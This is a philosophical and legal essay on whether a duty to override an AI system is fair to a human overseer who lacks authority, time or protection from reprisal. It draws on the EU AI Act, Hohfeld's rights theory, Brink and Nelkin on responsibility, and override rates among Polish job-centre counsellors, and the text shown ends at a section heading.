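# Authority, time and protection from reprisal: what a person needs before a duty to override an AI system is fair

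## What a duty to override asks of a person

Human oversight of AI is the practice of having people monitor an automated system and step in when it goes wrong. For example, a radiologist checks the findings of software that reads head scans, and a bank employee reviews the credit scores that a model gives to applicants. Researchers studied human oversight of automated systems in aviation, nuclear power and factory production for decades before the current generation of AI. Laws, professional codes and company policies now often make oversight a duty and hold a particular person responsible for catching the system's mistakes. Whether that is fair to her depends on what she has to work with, much of which her employer controls.

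*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers, defines human oversight as a deliberate activity intended to mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. "Deliberate" means that an organisation designates people for the role, trains them and gives them a place in its structure. Those people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. To be able to intervene, they must understand enough to recognise that something is wrong and have enough control to do something about it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues warn that an organisation creates an illusion of human control when it gives people the responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

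### Terms, and an example

An *overseer* is a person whom an organisation assigns to check an automated system's outputs and intervene when they are wrong. To *override* is to replace or disregard one output. To *halt* is to stop the system until someone restarts it. The *override duty* is the overseer's legal, professional or moral duty to override an output or halt the system when the system errs. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, and the *provider* is the one that built it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking.

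In an invented case, an AI system at a health insurer reads each incoming claim and recommends paying it, paying part of it or refusing it. A reviewer sees the recommendation with the claim file and a line or two of reasons, and her job description requires her to correct wrong recommendations. The system recommends refusing a physiotherapy bill as a duplicate of an earlier one. The treatment notes, some pages into the file, show two sessions on two dates.

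To do what her job description demands, the reviewer has to read the notes, not just the summary line, and see that the stated reason is false. Then she has to change the refusal to a payment, and the change has to stand after the claim leaves her desk. She must also be willing to do the same the next day. If the system makes this mistake with every patient who has repeat sessions, correcting her own files will not be enough, and the remedy may be to halt the system until someone repairs it. Her job description does not cover how long she may spend on a file, who may reverse her, or what her manager will think of a reviewer who corrects more recommendations than her colleagues do.

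The duty to override applies only when the system errs. A reviewer who replaces sound recommendations with bad ones also fails at her job, so a high override rate (the share of automated recommendations that reviewers change) does not by itself show that she does it well.

Under the philosophical principle that "ought implies can", a person has a duty to do something only if she is able to do it, so a reviewer whose software gives her no way to change a refusal has no duty to change it. It is harder to say whether she is "able" to make a correction that she could make only by risking her job.

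### What the EU AI Act requires

The main legal example of human oversight is the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I. Others are high-risk because they have uses listed in Annex III, in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services.

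Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Its full text appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up version of the amended Act. The article lists five things the system must enable an overseer to do, which for the claims reviewer are roughly as follows.

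| Article 14(4): the overseer can | At the insurer |
|---|---|
| understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions | She knows that the system handles repeat treatments badly, and notices when refusals of them climb |
| remain aware of automation bias | She knows that a long run of plausible recommendations tempts her to stop opening the files |
| interpret the output correctly | She can tell a refusal that rests on a policy exclusion from one that rests on a suspected duplicate |
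| decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She changes the refusal to a payment |
| intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state | She stops the system from processing further claims |

Article 14 gives a fairly complete account of what a person needs from a machine in order to correct it, but it has limits. The system must enable these things only "as appropriate and proportionate", so an overseer cannot assume she will have all five in full. The provision on automation bias aims at awareness, but a reviewer may be aware that she is approving recommendations too quickly and have no time to do anything else. The article also places its obligation on the provider and imposes no duty on the overseer. The claims reviewer owes her override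 duty to her employer under her job description, and perhaps to patients on moral grounds.

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance from their faces or other bodily features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt where EU or national law considers the two-person rule disproportionate.

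Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign human oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This is the closest the Act comes to requiring what can be called institutional standing, meaning the authority, freedom from productivity pressure and protection that an organisation gives its overseers. Article 3 defines neither "authority" in this sense nor "support". The wording of Article 26 does not settle whether a deployer must supply *formal authority*, which rules or job descriptions grant, or *real authority*, which an overseer can use in practice without needing permission and with her decision standing afterwards. An insurer could argue that a reviewer has authority because her job description grants it, even if a supervisor has to approve every change she makes. The word "necessary" favours real authority, since authority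 that cannot correct an output is of little use for oversight. The plain-language summary on the European Commission's *Article 26* page reduces the requirement to "competent human oversight" and leaves out authority and support, though the summary has no legal force.

Under the third paragraph of Article 26, the duty to choose suitable overseers does not affect the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" in carrying out the oversight measures that the provider has indicated. On a broad reading, the insurer may decide as it likes how many reviewers to employ, how long they have for each claim and how managers judge them. On a narrower reading, because the freedom exists for the purpose of implementing oversight measures, the insurer may choose how to implement them but may not make arrangements that defeat them. The narrower reading fits better with the preceding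 paragraph, because an employer who allows no time for checking has hardly provided the necessary support. Still, the text gives an overseer no figure or minimum to cite.

More specific terms could bind an employer by one route, the provider's instructions for use. Article 13 requires these instructions to describe the human oversight measures, and Article 26 requires the deployer to take technical and organisational measures to follow the instructions. A provider could specify that a reviewer needs a certain amount of time for each file, or that managers should not set targets for agreement with the system. But nothing in the two articles on oversight requires a provider to be that specific, and a company that markets its software as a way to save labour has a commercial reason to leave such terms out.

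Article 26 places the duty to stop a system on the organisation. A deployer that has reason to think that using the system according to its instructions may present a risk, as the Act defines it, must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. Someone like the claims reviewer will often be best placed to give the deployer that reason, but the article does not oblige the deployer to give her a channel for reporting it.

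Neither article mentions protection from dismissal or lesser penalties for overriding. An insurer could comply with the wording of both and still give its most careful reviewer a poor evaluation for being slow. Another EU law, the Platform Work Directive of 2024, does protect the people who oversee automated decisions at digital labour platforms. The AI Act also leaves room to add protection, since Article 2(11) allows the Union and its member states to keep or introduce rules more favourable to workers where employers use AI, and to encourage or allow collective agreements that do the same. Article 26(3) leaves the deployer's other obligations under EU and national law intact, including existing prohibitions in employment law.

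### The amendments of July 2026

The EU amended the Act in the summer of 2026 and postponed these duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains in its recitals that technical standards and national supervisory structures had arrived late, which made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected. The amending regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and, according to the Slovenian regulator's notice, AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), entered into force on 27 July.

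The Act's wording on oversight has not changed. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces Article 26 from the official consolidated text of 27 July 2026, and the article's second and third paragraphs match the earlier version word for word. All of the Act's rules were originally due to apply by 2 August 2027, but the provisions that contain Articles 14 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems that Annex III covers, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because of the product laws in Annex I. As of October 2026, neither article is binding yet.

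Many systems will stay outside the rules even after those dates. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, except that providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. A private employer that buys a high-risk system before the relevant date and doesn't significantly change its design could have people overseeing it for years without owing them anything under Article 26.

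The legislators also softened Article 4, on AI literacy, which applies to AI systems generally. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure, to their best extent, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. It now requires them to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, and they need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. Article 26 still sets a stricter requirement of competence and training for people who oversee high-risk systems.

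This distinction matters for the claims reviewer because Articles 14 and 26 may never apply to her work. The insurance entry in Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, as PensionsEurope (2026), an industry association, stressed when it objected to a wider reading. The Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk categories on 19 May 2026, according to a newsletter by Lehtmets (2026). Under that draft, as William Fry's *High risk AI in financial services* explains, a system that an insurer uses solely for managing claims falls outside the life and health insurance category. The final guidelines may differ, but if the draft holds, the Act supports the reviewer mostly through the softened Article 4. If the same insurer had put her in charge of a system that sets premiums, Articles 14 and 26 would eventually apply, and Article 27 would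 also require the insurer to assess the effects on fundamental rights and describe in that assessment how it carries out human oversight.

Many overseers will be in the reviewer's position, with a duty that comes from an employer's policy or a professional code and no statute that specifies what they must have in return. The Act is useful for them as a checklist all the same, and its omissions are as relevant as its contents. The claim that an override duty is fair only to someone with institutional standing breaks down into three conditions:

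- **Authority:** the overseer can override an output and halt the system in practice, without asking permission and with her decision standing afterwards.
- **Time:** she has long enough to check each output, and works under no *conformity target*, a performance measure that rewards agreement with the system or penalises departures from it.
- **Protection from reprisal:** her employer does not dismiss her, mark her down or give her worse shifts for a *good-faith override*, one she had reasonable grounds for at the time, whether or not it proves correct.

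## Whether being able to override includes being free to

The case for treating authority, time and protection from reprisal as conditions of a fair override duty rests on a short argument:

1. A person has a duty to do something only if she is able to do it.
2. Being able to override takes more than skill and a working control.
3. An overseer who lacks authority, time or protection from reprisal is unable to override, or less able to.
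4. An override duty is therefore void for such an overseer, or at least unfair to her.

The argument is weakest where it falls back on milder claims, with "or less able to" in the third step and "or at least unfair to her" in the fourth. If an overseer is unable to override, the principle that ought implies can means she has no duty to do so. But the principle doesn't allow for degrees, so if she is merely less able, calling the duty unfair needs some other justification. The invented insurer might treat its claims reviewer's corrections as comments, give her forty seconds for each file, or dismiss reviewers who change too many recommendations. One argument may not cover all of these cases.

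### What "can" covers

Philosophers usually associate the principle that "ought" implies "can" with Immanuel Kant. According to PhilPapers' *Ought Implies Can*, a short guide to the literature, scholars debate that attribution, and critics have attacked the principle in many ways since the 1960s. Its consequences for an overseer depend mostly on what "can" means.

Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, argues that a person has an obligation at a given time only if she has both the ability and the opportunity to meet it at that time. Ability means having the skills, physical capacities and knowledge the act requires, and opportunity means being in a situation that allows her to use them. A strong chess player has the ability to beat a weaker one, but she has no opportunity to do so if the other player refuses to play.

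Vranas argues that people are obligated to do only what they have the ability and opportunity to do. Someone with an obligation to do something has a reason to do it. A reason for action must be a reason for one of her potential actions, which are by definition those she has the ability and opportunity to perform. He concedes that the middle step may be more controversial than the principle itself. A critic could say that the reviewer has a reason to pay a wrongly refused bill even if her software will not let her, since the patient ought to get the money. Vranas points out in another context that "ought" does not always ascribe an obligation, as in "everyone ought to be happy". Similarly, it can be true that the patient ought to get the money even if the reviewer has no obligation to pay it.

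The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) makes a related distinction between general and specific ability. A trained tennis player miles from a court and without a racquet still has the general ability to serve, but she has the specific ability only when she is at the service line with a racquet and ball. Kittle observes in *On General and Non-General Abilities* that having a general ability in this sense does not entail having an opportunity to use it. An insurer that defends its oversight by listing its reviewers' qualifications has shown that they have general ability, but the duty to correct a particular file requires specific ability, which depends on whether the reviewer can open the treatment notes and change the decision that day.

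The principle helps the overseer much less against threats. In Vranas's sense, a person can do something even if it would kill her and so nobody could reasonably expect it of her. She can also do something she cannot bring herself to do, such as reach into a cesspool for her wallet. A reviewer who would lose her job for changing a refusal is therefore able to change it. The threat matters only when she weighs the obligation against her other reasons. The obligations in Vranas's principle are *pro tanto*, which means that each one rests on some reason for acting and that weightier reasons may defeat it.

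Everyday speech has a looser "can", as when someone says she can't come to dinner because she has to work. An advocate of protection from reprisal might use this sense to say that nobody "can" override an AI system if she would lose her job for it. But "ought implies can" would excuse too much if "can" were read this way. For example, nobody would have a duty to testify against a violent defendant if testifying carried a serious risk. In *I Ought, Therefore I Can Obey*, Vranas (2018) believes that many alternative readings of "ought", "implies" and "can" produce indefensible principles, and this looks like one of them. The case for protection needs a premise about how much it is fair to ask of someone, which "ought implies can" does not contain.

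### Corrections that have no effect

The reviewer with no authority is in a different position from a colleague under threat. Suppose she types "pay" over the refusal, but the insurer's procedure treats her entry as a comment and the refusal letter goes out anyway. She has not overridden anything, even though she had the skill and the knowledge and typed what a reviewer with authority would have typed.

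*Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913), by the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, breaks rights down into simpler parts, one of which he called a *power*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Rights* defines a power as the ability to alter one's own or another person's rights and duties. When a ship's captain orders a midshipman to scrub the deck, the midshipman acquires a duty to do it, but the same order from a passenger creates no duty. Overriding a claims decision requires a power like the captain's, since its point is to change what the insurer must do for the patient. A reviewer whose corrections count only as comments lacks that power, whatever her training. Hohfeld called the lack of a power a *disability*.

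A formal power can also mean little in practice. An admiral can relieve a captain of command, and a supervisor at the insurer may be able to undo whatever the reviewer does. The reviewer would need what Hohfeld calls an *immunity*, which a person has when someone else lacks the ability to alter her rights or the duties she has created. Authority that an overseer can use consists of a power and some immunity from reversal. The immunity need not be complete. A supervisor who reopens a few of the reviewer's decisions and gives reasons leaves most of her authority intact, but one who restores the system's recommendation by default takes it away.

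Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) draw the same distinction in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, which looks at how oversight is designed. They hold that an overseer has no effective influence if she has only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that malfunctions or an environment that disregards her actions by default. This puts an organisation that ignores its overseers on a level with a broken button. In a footnote they distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive, such as pressing a stop button for fun and halting a whole production line. On this distinction, a reviewer who would lose her job for overriding the system has a real but unattractive option, while one whose entries are treated only as comments has a pseudo-option.

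On what philosophers call the conditional analysis of ability, a person is able to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. The analysis has drawn much criticism as a general theory, but it works well enough to separate the two cases here. If the reviewer without authority tried to change the refusal, it would stand. If the threatened reviewer tried, the patient would get the money.

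A power to override also differs from permission to use it. Suppose the insurer's software accepts any change a reviewer enters, her job description tells her to correct every error, and a memo forbids her to change a refusal without prior approval. She has the power to override but lacks what Hohfeld called a *privilege*, the absence of a duty not to do something. If approval to correct a mistaken refusal does not come in time, she can obey the job description or the memo, but not both. Because she can correct the claim and can also leave it alone, "ought implies can" does not cancel either instruction on its own. It does rule out a duty to obey both, and the insurer would be unreasonable to discipline her for whichever one she breaks.

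A duty may also lapse partway through the day, since obligations and abilities can both change over time. Vranas discusses a student who went to the cinema instead of writing a paper and at 8:57 can no longer hand it in by nine, and a debtor who is robbed ten minutes before a loan falls due. On his account, both obligations expire once the person cannot meet them, and typically new ones that she can meet replace them, such as repaying the loan as soon as possible. The reviewer's duty to pay a bill likewise expires when she can no longer reverse the refusal, and a duty to report the error may replace it. A person can still have broken a duty that has since expired, which is a reply to opponents who say that this account lets people shed their duties by making themselves unable to perform them. If a reviewer idled until the payment run closed, her colleagues can blame her for not correcting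 the claim that morning, when she still could.

It would be wrong to blame an overseer who never had the power to override the system, though she may still feel bad about the result. Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, recall Bernard Williams's example of a truck driver who, through no fault of his own, kills a child who runs into the road. Williams thought it appropriate for the driver to feel a kind of regret that is distinct from guilt and that a bystander would not feel. An overseer might reasonably feel something similar about the patient if the organisation discarded her correction.

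### Too little time, and fair opportunity

Suppose a reviewer has the authority to override the AI system on any file, but has only forty seconds for each, and some files contain ten pages of treatment notes. She can check any one file properly if she neglects others, but she cannot check them all. "Ought implies can" therefore rules out a duty to check them all. It would be odd to say that she still has a firm duty to check each one, since fulfilling all of those duties would mean checking every file. Her duty most plausibly shrinks to something she can do, such as spending her time where errors are likely or would do most harm.

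That still leaves the errors she misses. Vranas's principle concerns objective obligations, which depend on the facts of a person's situation, not on what she has good grounds to believe. On this view, a reviewer who passes a false refusal may have had an obligation to correct it even though she had no reason to suspect an error. Nobody could sensibly blame her for missing it. Her defence comes from a different principle, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated for criminal punishment. He held that those whom the law punishes should have had the normal capacities to obey it and "a fair opportunity to exercise these capacities".

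Brink and Nelkin develop Hart's idea into a general account of responsibility with two main parts. *Normative competence* is the capacity to recognise reasons for and against an action and to act on them. *Situational control* means being in external circumstances that give a person a fair chance to use that capacity. Someone who falls short in either respect has an excuse, and because both come in degrees, so do responsibility and excuse. Unlike "ought implies can", this account makes being less able morally relevant. Their main example of lost situational control is coercion, and they do not discuss workloads. But extending the account to a hurried reviewer seems fair, because her problem also lies in her situation, not her competence.

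Brink and Nelkin suggest that a person may need less capacity to be responsible for a wrong when it is especially clear and nobody is pressuring her than when the issue is unclear or the pressure strong. A claims reviewer with forty seconds can notice that a refusal letter names the wrong patient. She has little excuse for letting that through, but a much better one for missing a second session that appears only on page seven.

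The attention a reviewer can give one file is weak evidence of what she can keep up across several hundred. An insurer might answer that she could have found the time for a bill because she would have found it if the bill had been her own mother's. Some philosophers have argued this way about temptation. Kant remarked that a man who calls his lust irresistible would resist it if a gallows stood outside the door. Brink and Nelkin reply with the case of an agoraphobe who would leave her house only under an imminent threat of death. That she would go out in that one case does not make her responsible for staying in on all other days.

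Holding her responsible for every error that gets past her would be *strict liability*, or liability without fault. Brink and Nelkin regard this as deeply problematic in criminal law, where it leads to blame and imprisonment, but note that tort law tolerates some of it because the penalty is money. Discipline at work falls between the two, closer to the criminal side when it ends in dismissal and a damaged reputation.

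Morse (2023), in *Criminal Responsibility Reconsidered*, a review of a later book by Brink, says he does not see what fair opportunity adds to the specific criteria of competence and situational control. For overseers that criticism is partly right, since the idea of fair opportunity does not determine whether forty seconds is enough, which depends on the files. Husak (2025), in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, argues that Brink's theory cannot account for the moral relevance of ignorance of wrongdoing. If he is right, an overseer's ignorance might reduce her blame even when she had a fair chance to notice the error. This would matter in many cases, because most overseers who let an error through do not know that they are doing it.

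### Threats, and costs too high to demand

A reviewer who expects to be dismissed for correcting a claim still has the ability, the opportunity and the power to correct it. If she has a defence for leaving it uncorrected, it is that correcting it would require too great a sacrifice, which can be argued in two ways.

A person who complies with a threat may have a justification or an excuse. In the criminal law of necessity, she has a *justification* if she chose the lesser of two evils, and so did nothing wrong. She has an *excuse* if the act was wrong, because it did more harm than was threatened, but the pressure was more than anyone could expect her to resist. Brink and Nelkin cite the Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal statutes. Under its test, a threat excuses when a person of reasonable firmness would have been unable to resist it, provided that she was not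 responsible for being under duress. In their standard example, robbers force someone to drive the getaway car by threatening to injure her or a person she loves.

Losing a job is less serious than physical injury, and a poor evaluation is far less serious, so few threatened overseers will have anything close to a full excuse. But Brink and Nelkin also hold that the hardness of a choice comes in degrees, so a lesser threat can still reduce blame. The threat need not come from a person either, as in their example of Aristotle's captain, who throws valuable cargo overboard to save his ship in a storm.

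Moral philosophers discuss similar limits in debates about demandingness. Critics of utilitarianism, Bernard Williams among the earliest, object that a duty always to produce the most good would make generous and heroic acts compulsory. If morality limits the sacrifice it requires, an override that calls for more would be admirable but optional. This defence is stronger than an excuse, because an overseer who declines to make that sacrifice has broken no duty. It is also hard to use, because people disagree widely about where the limit lies.

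The word "unable" in the original argument covers cases where overriding is impossible, where the overseer's capacity is limited, and where overriding would demand too great a sacrifice. Without authority she cannot override, so she has no duty to. Without enough time she can check only some of the system's decisions, so her duty is smaller and she is less to blame for the errors she misses. Without protection from reprisal she can still override, and whether she must depends on how what she stands to lose compares with the harm to the person the system has wronged. The principle that "ought implies can" fully explains the effect of missing authority and partly explains the effect of missing time, but it does not excuse an overseer whose only obstacle is a threat.

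In Hohfeld's scheme, protection from reprisal can also be either an immunity or a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a professor whose university may not fire her for publishing unpopular views, and classes her right as an immunity because the university lacks the power to fire her for that. An overseer with such an immunity would keep her post whatever her manager decided. If she had a claim instead, her employer would have a duty not to dismiss her, but could break that duty and leave her out of work with a grievance. Both protections reduce the risk of overriding, but a claim reduces it less for someone with rent due next month.

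### Protection and the four conditions of effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues hold that a human overseer is effective at reducing risks if and only if she meets all four of their conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | Her change turns the refusal into a payment |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the situation, including what would reduce the risk | She sees that the notes show two sessions, and knows how to enter the correction |
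| Self-control | She can decide on any course of action open to her and follow it through | She is alert, and acts on her own decision |
| Fitting intentions | She intends to reduce risks, with suitable regard to other interests | She wants the claim decided correctly |

They treat the combination of causal power, epistemic access and self-control as equivalent to moral responsibility, so on their account an effective overseer is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. They say that effectiveness comes in degrees and that the level an overseer needs depends on the setting.

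Authority belongs with causal power. Time belongs mainly with epistemic access, since Sterz and colleagues list time pressure as a factor that can keep an overseer from knowing enough. In extreme cases, such as when an overseer has only a split second to overwrite an output, they say it limits causal power too. Protection from reprisal is harder to place. Their list of factors that help or hinder oversight does not include reprisal, though they say the list is not exhaustive. The closest factor on it is accountability, since an overseer who must file a report after every override may leave an output alone if she believes she would have no good explanation for changing it.

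Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) study how attackers might corrupt oversight in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*. They treat threats as a problem of self-control, on the grounds that whoever threatens an overseer is steering her actions. That description suits blackmail, but it has an awkward consequence when applied to a manager who frowns on overrides. Under the four conditions, an overseer without self-control is not morally responsible at all, so a hint about next year's bonus would relieve her of all responsibility.

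Protection could go under fitting intentions instead, but that would judge a frightened reviewer too harshly. The placement has some support. Sterz and colleagues say that an overseer's intentions may be unfit because she lacks motivation or has conflicting interests, and a reviewer who fears for her job has an interest in agreeing with the system. Ditz and colleagues likewise allow that poor working conditions may erode motivation, and Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, argue that research has overlooked how work design helps keep overseers motivated. But the frightened reviewer would then count as fully responsible and badly motivated, which puts her in the same category as the racist overseer in an example from Sterz and colleagues, who overwrites a university admission system's high rankings of people of colour.

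Fear of reprisal can be a matter of control or of motivation, depending on the threat. A threat of violence takes away a person's control over what she does, while a mild threat gives her a motive to look away. Dismissal falls between them, closer to one or the other depending on her savings and her chances of finding other work. The category matters because an organisation that treats fear as a motivation problem will try to fix it with training and encouragement, when the cause is its own disciplinary policy.

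The framework is also about whether oversight is effective, not whether the duty to override is fair. A reviewer who would correct errors whatever the consequences for her meets all four conditions without any protection, and an insurer that managed to hire only such people would have effective oversight. In an ordinary workforce some people will give in to pressure, so protection still matters to effectiveness. It matters to fairness even if nobody gives in, because the fearless reviewer also suffers for doing what her employer told her to do.

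Sterz and colleagues also compare their conditions with the EU's AI Act. They find causal power and self-control in Article 14's provisions on overriding and stopping a system, and epistemic access in its provisions on understanding the system. They read Article 26(2), which requires competence, training, authority and support, as calling for epistemic access and causal power. The Act has little that directly corresponds to fitting intentions, because it regulates actions. If protection from reprisal works largely through an overseer's motives, a law that regulates actions will tend to omit it, and Articles 14 and 26 do omit it.

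### A nurse and two alerts

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and disciplines nurses who ignore the system's instructions. One night a nurse gets an alert with an instruction to give a patient a large volume of intravenous fluid quickly. The patient's kidneys have failed, and according to his notes, that much fluid could fill his lungs. The nurse has read the notes and knows the instruction is wrong for him.

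The nurse is able to override the alert more easily than the claims reviewer can correct a claim. The reviewer's correction works only if the insurer treats it as binding, whereas the nurse can withhold the fluid by not connecting the bag. She needs no power in Hohfeld's sense to do that. She would need one if a colleague coming on shift would otherwise follow the alert, because she would then have to cancel the instruction as well as decline to carry it out.

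Any reprisal by the hospital would be a lesser evil than a patient who cannot breathe, so complying would not be justified and the nurse's duty stands. Nor would the threat of a written warning excuse her, because a person of reasonable firmness would accept one to avoid endangering a patient. If she stood to lose her licence and had a family to support, more people would sympathise with her for giving way, but the excuse would be partial at best. She could also telephone a doctor and ask for a written order to withhold the fluid, which would protect the patient and probably her too. Her excuse for giving the fluid weakens as that call becomes easier to make.

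On another day the system tells her to repeat readings she took ten minutes earlier from a healthy patient who is about to go home. The alert is wrong again, and obeying it will delay him by a quarter of an hour. As before, the hospital would discipline her for ignoring it. Here a mark on her record is worse than the delay, so she may obey the alert without wronging the patient. His time still gives her some reason to override, but she can respond to that reason reasonably well by apologising to him and reporting the false alert. If the system produces fifty such alerts a day, the delays add up to considerable harm, but no nurse can remove that harm by taking a reprimand over one alert. The hospital should repair the system or change its policy.

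Cases between these two are harder. If the wrong instruction would leave someone in pain for an extra hour, the answer depends on how much weight the nurse may give to her own interests. Brink and Nelkin raise this point about duress in general. The comparison of evils changes if morality allows people an *agent-centred prerogative*, a permission to count their own interests for more than a stranger's. With that permission, the nurse might be justified in letting the patient suffer the extra hour to keep her record clean, but she might not be if she must weigh both their interests equally.

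The strength of the duty also depends on how certain the overseer is. The nurse knows that both alerts are wrong, but overseers often only suspect it. The harm to the patient is then only probable, while the reprisal may be close to certain, so a threat of reprisal weakens the duty most when the overseer is least sure. Somebody else should also take a second look in those cases, but a nurse who fears discipline is unlikely to ask for one.

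### What professionals may have to bear

Some jobs require people to make personal sacrifices. A firefighter may not refuse to enter a building just because it is burning, and most people expect doctors to treat infectious patients. Nursing is such a profession, with training, status and a code of ethics that patients rely on. It therefore seems too lenient to release the nurse from her duty as soon as it requires a sacrifice. This objection is strong in the case of the fluid, because a profession should not let its members harm patients whenever a manager pressures them.

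A defender of the three conditions can accept this and still say that the nurse deserves less blame. Unlike a justification, an excuse applies only when someone has done wrong. The nurse who gives the fluid because she fears for her licence has breached her duty, and owes the patient an explanation and whatever help she can give. But others should judge her less harshly than a nurse who gave it out of indifference. On this view, professional duties can be as strict as patients need, while blame reflects how hard those duties are to meet.

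The reply works less well for the claims reviewer. She may have no professional code and no licence, and she took an office job. Her contract can oblige her to put up with ordinary burdens, such as extra work and an irritated supervisor. But it is hard to read the contract as consent to lose her job for doing what it requires.

Both women also differ from a firefighter, whose danger comes from a fire that his employer did not start and is trying to put out. The harm an overseer faces for correcting an error often comes from the same organisation that gave her the duty, and the organisation could remove that threat with a memo. This hardly affects whether she is excused, since a choice is just as hard whether a storm or a manager causes it, but it greatly affects who may complain. The patient who got the fluid and his family can hold the nurse to her duty even though she was frightened, but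 the hospital cannot fairly discipline her for giving the fluid when it would have disciplined her for withholding it.

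## How often workers depart from automated recommendations, and why

Records from two public services give some idea of how often workers depart from automated recommendations. Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people between 2014 and 2019, and their staff changed very few of its results. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a scoring tool marked some reports of child abuse and neglect for mandatory investigation, and hotline staff overrode about a third of those markings in 2016 and 2017. The figures are old, and both systems were much simpler than the AI that companies use in 2026. They are still useful because staff in both places had a formal way to disagree with the system, and researchers could count how often they used it.

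### Job centres in Poland

The Polish government introduced its profiling system in May 2014, and about 340 local job centres used it until 15 June 2019. Flaszyńska (2020), in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* ("Profiling help for an unemployed person"), explains that the labour ministry wanted public spending to get more people into work. It also wanted to identify people who had registered mainly to get health insurance and had little interest in the job centre's help.

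A counsellor interviewed each unemployed person using a questionnaire of 24 questions. The software filled in eight answers from existing records, such as the person's age, education and length of unemployment, and the counsellor picked the other 16 from fixed lists. The software used the score for each answer to calculate the person's "distance from the labour market" and "job readiness", then assigned one of three profiles.

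An unemployed person's profile decided what help they could ask for. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by the Warsaw sociologists Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, people in the second profile could apply for the widest range of services. The third profile, which covered about a third of the unemployed, excluded people from all the regular programmes and left them with special ones that job centres rarely ran. Nobody could appeal against a profile, so the main safeguard against a wrong one was the counsellor, who could change it. A 2015 report by Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights organisation, recommended a right of appeal, based on statistics from 100 job centres and interviews with officials and unemployed people.

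Counsellors in Poland's profiling scheme rarely changed an automated profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite ministry figures from 2015 in which staff had changed 0.58 per cent of profiles. Yet 49.3 per cent of counsellors had changed at least one, so about half knew how to change a profile and had been willing to do it. A missing or hidden control therefore cannot explain why they did it so seldom. *Poland*, Jędrzej Niklas's article for AlgorithmWatch, puts the early rate at just under 1 in 100. Some accounts say only that corrections stayed below 4 per cent.

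Changing a profile took more work than accepting it, because the counsellor had to type a justification. The software also recorded the change and displayed a highlighted warning that it was doing so. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska give the justification as one reason for the low rate, because writing it took time and the ministry could inspect the changes. Counsellors did not have to explain accepting a profile, even a wrong one, so the procedure exposed only those who disagreed with the software to scrutiny.

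Counsellors also had little time for each person. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. According to ministry statistics from December of that year, the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes, which Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska calculate as about 20 seconds per question. In 2015, 69 per cent of interviews took four minutes or less. Counsellors had to ask the questions and enter the answers in that time, so they can have had little left to consider whether the resulting profile suited the person.

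Niklas gives the same main reason, that staff lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but adds that they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. This is direct evidence that fear of reprisal kept some people from overriding an automated system, but it is thin, because Niklas does not say how many staff were afraid or what had happened to colleagues who changed a profile.

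Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, returned to the question with interviews, documents and statistics. They found that staff were critical of the algorithm but still reluctant to override it, partly because of government policy and the way their organisations worked. This doesn't fit well with automation bias, but it doesn't rule it out, because a counsellor may think the software useless in general and still accept its result for a particular person without checking it.

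Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, a preprint on the same scheme, observes that earlier research concentrated on the mental limitations that lead people to rely too much on automated systems. She proposes studying four other influences on front-line staff: policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology. Authority, time and protection from reprisal mostly fall under policy and the organisation, so if she is right, an employer who responds to a low override rate only by training staff to be more sceptical will miss much of the cause.

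### Whether the Polish profiles were wrong

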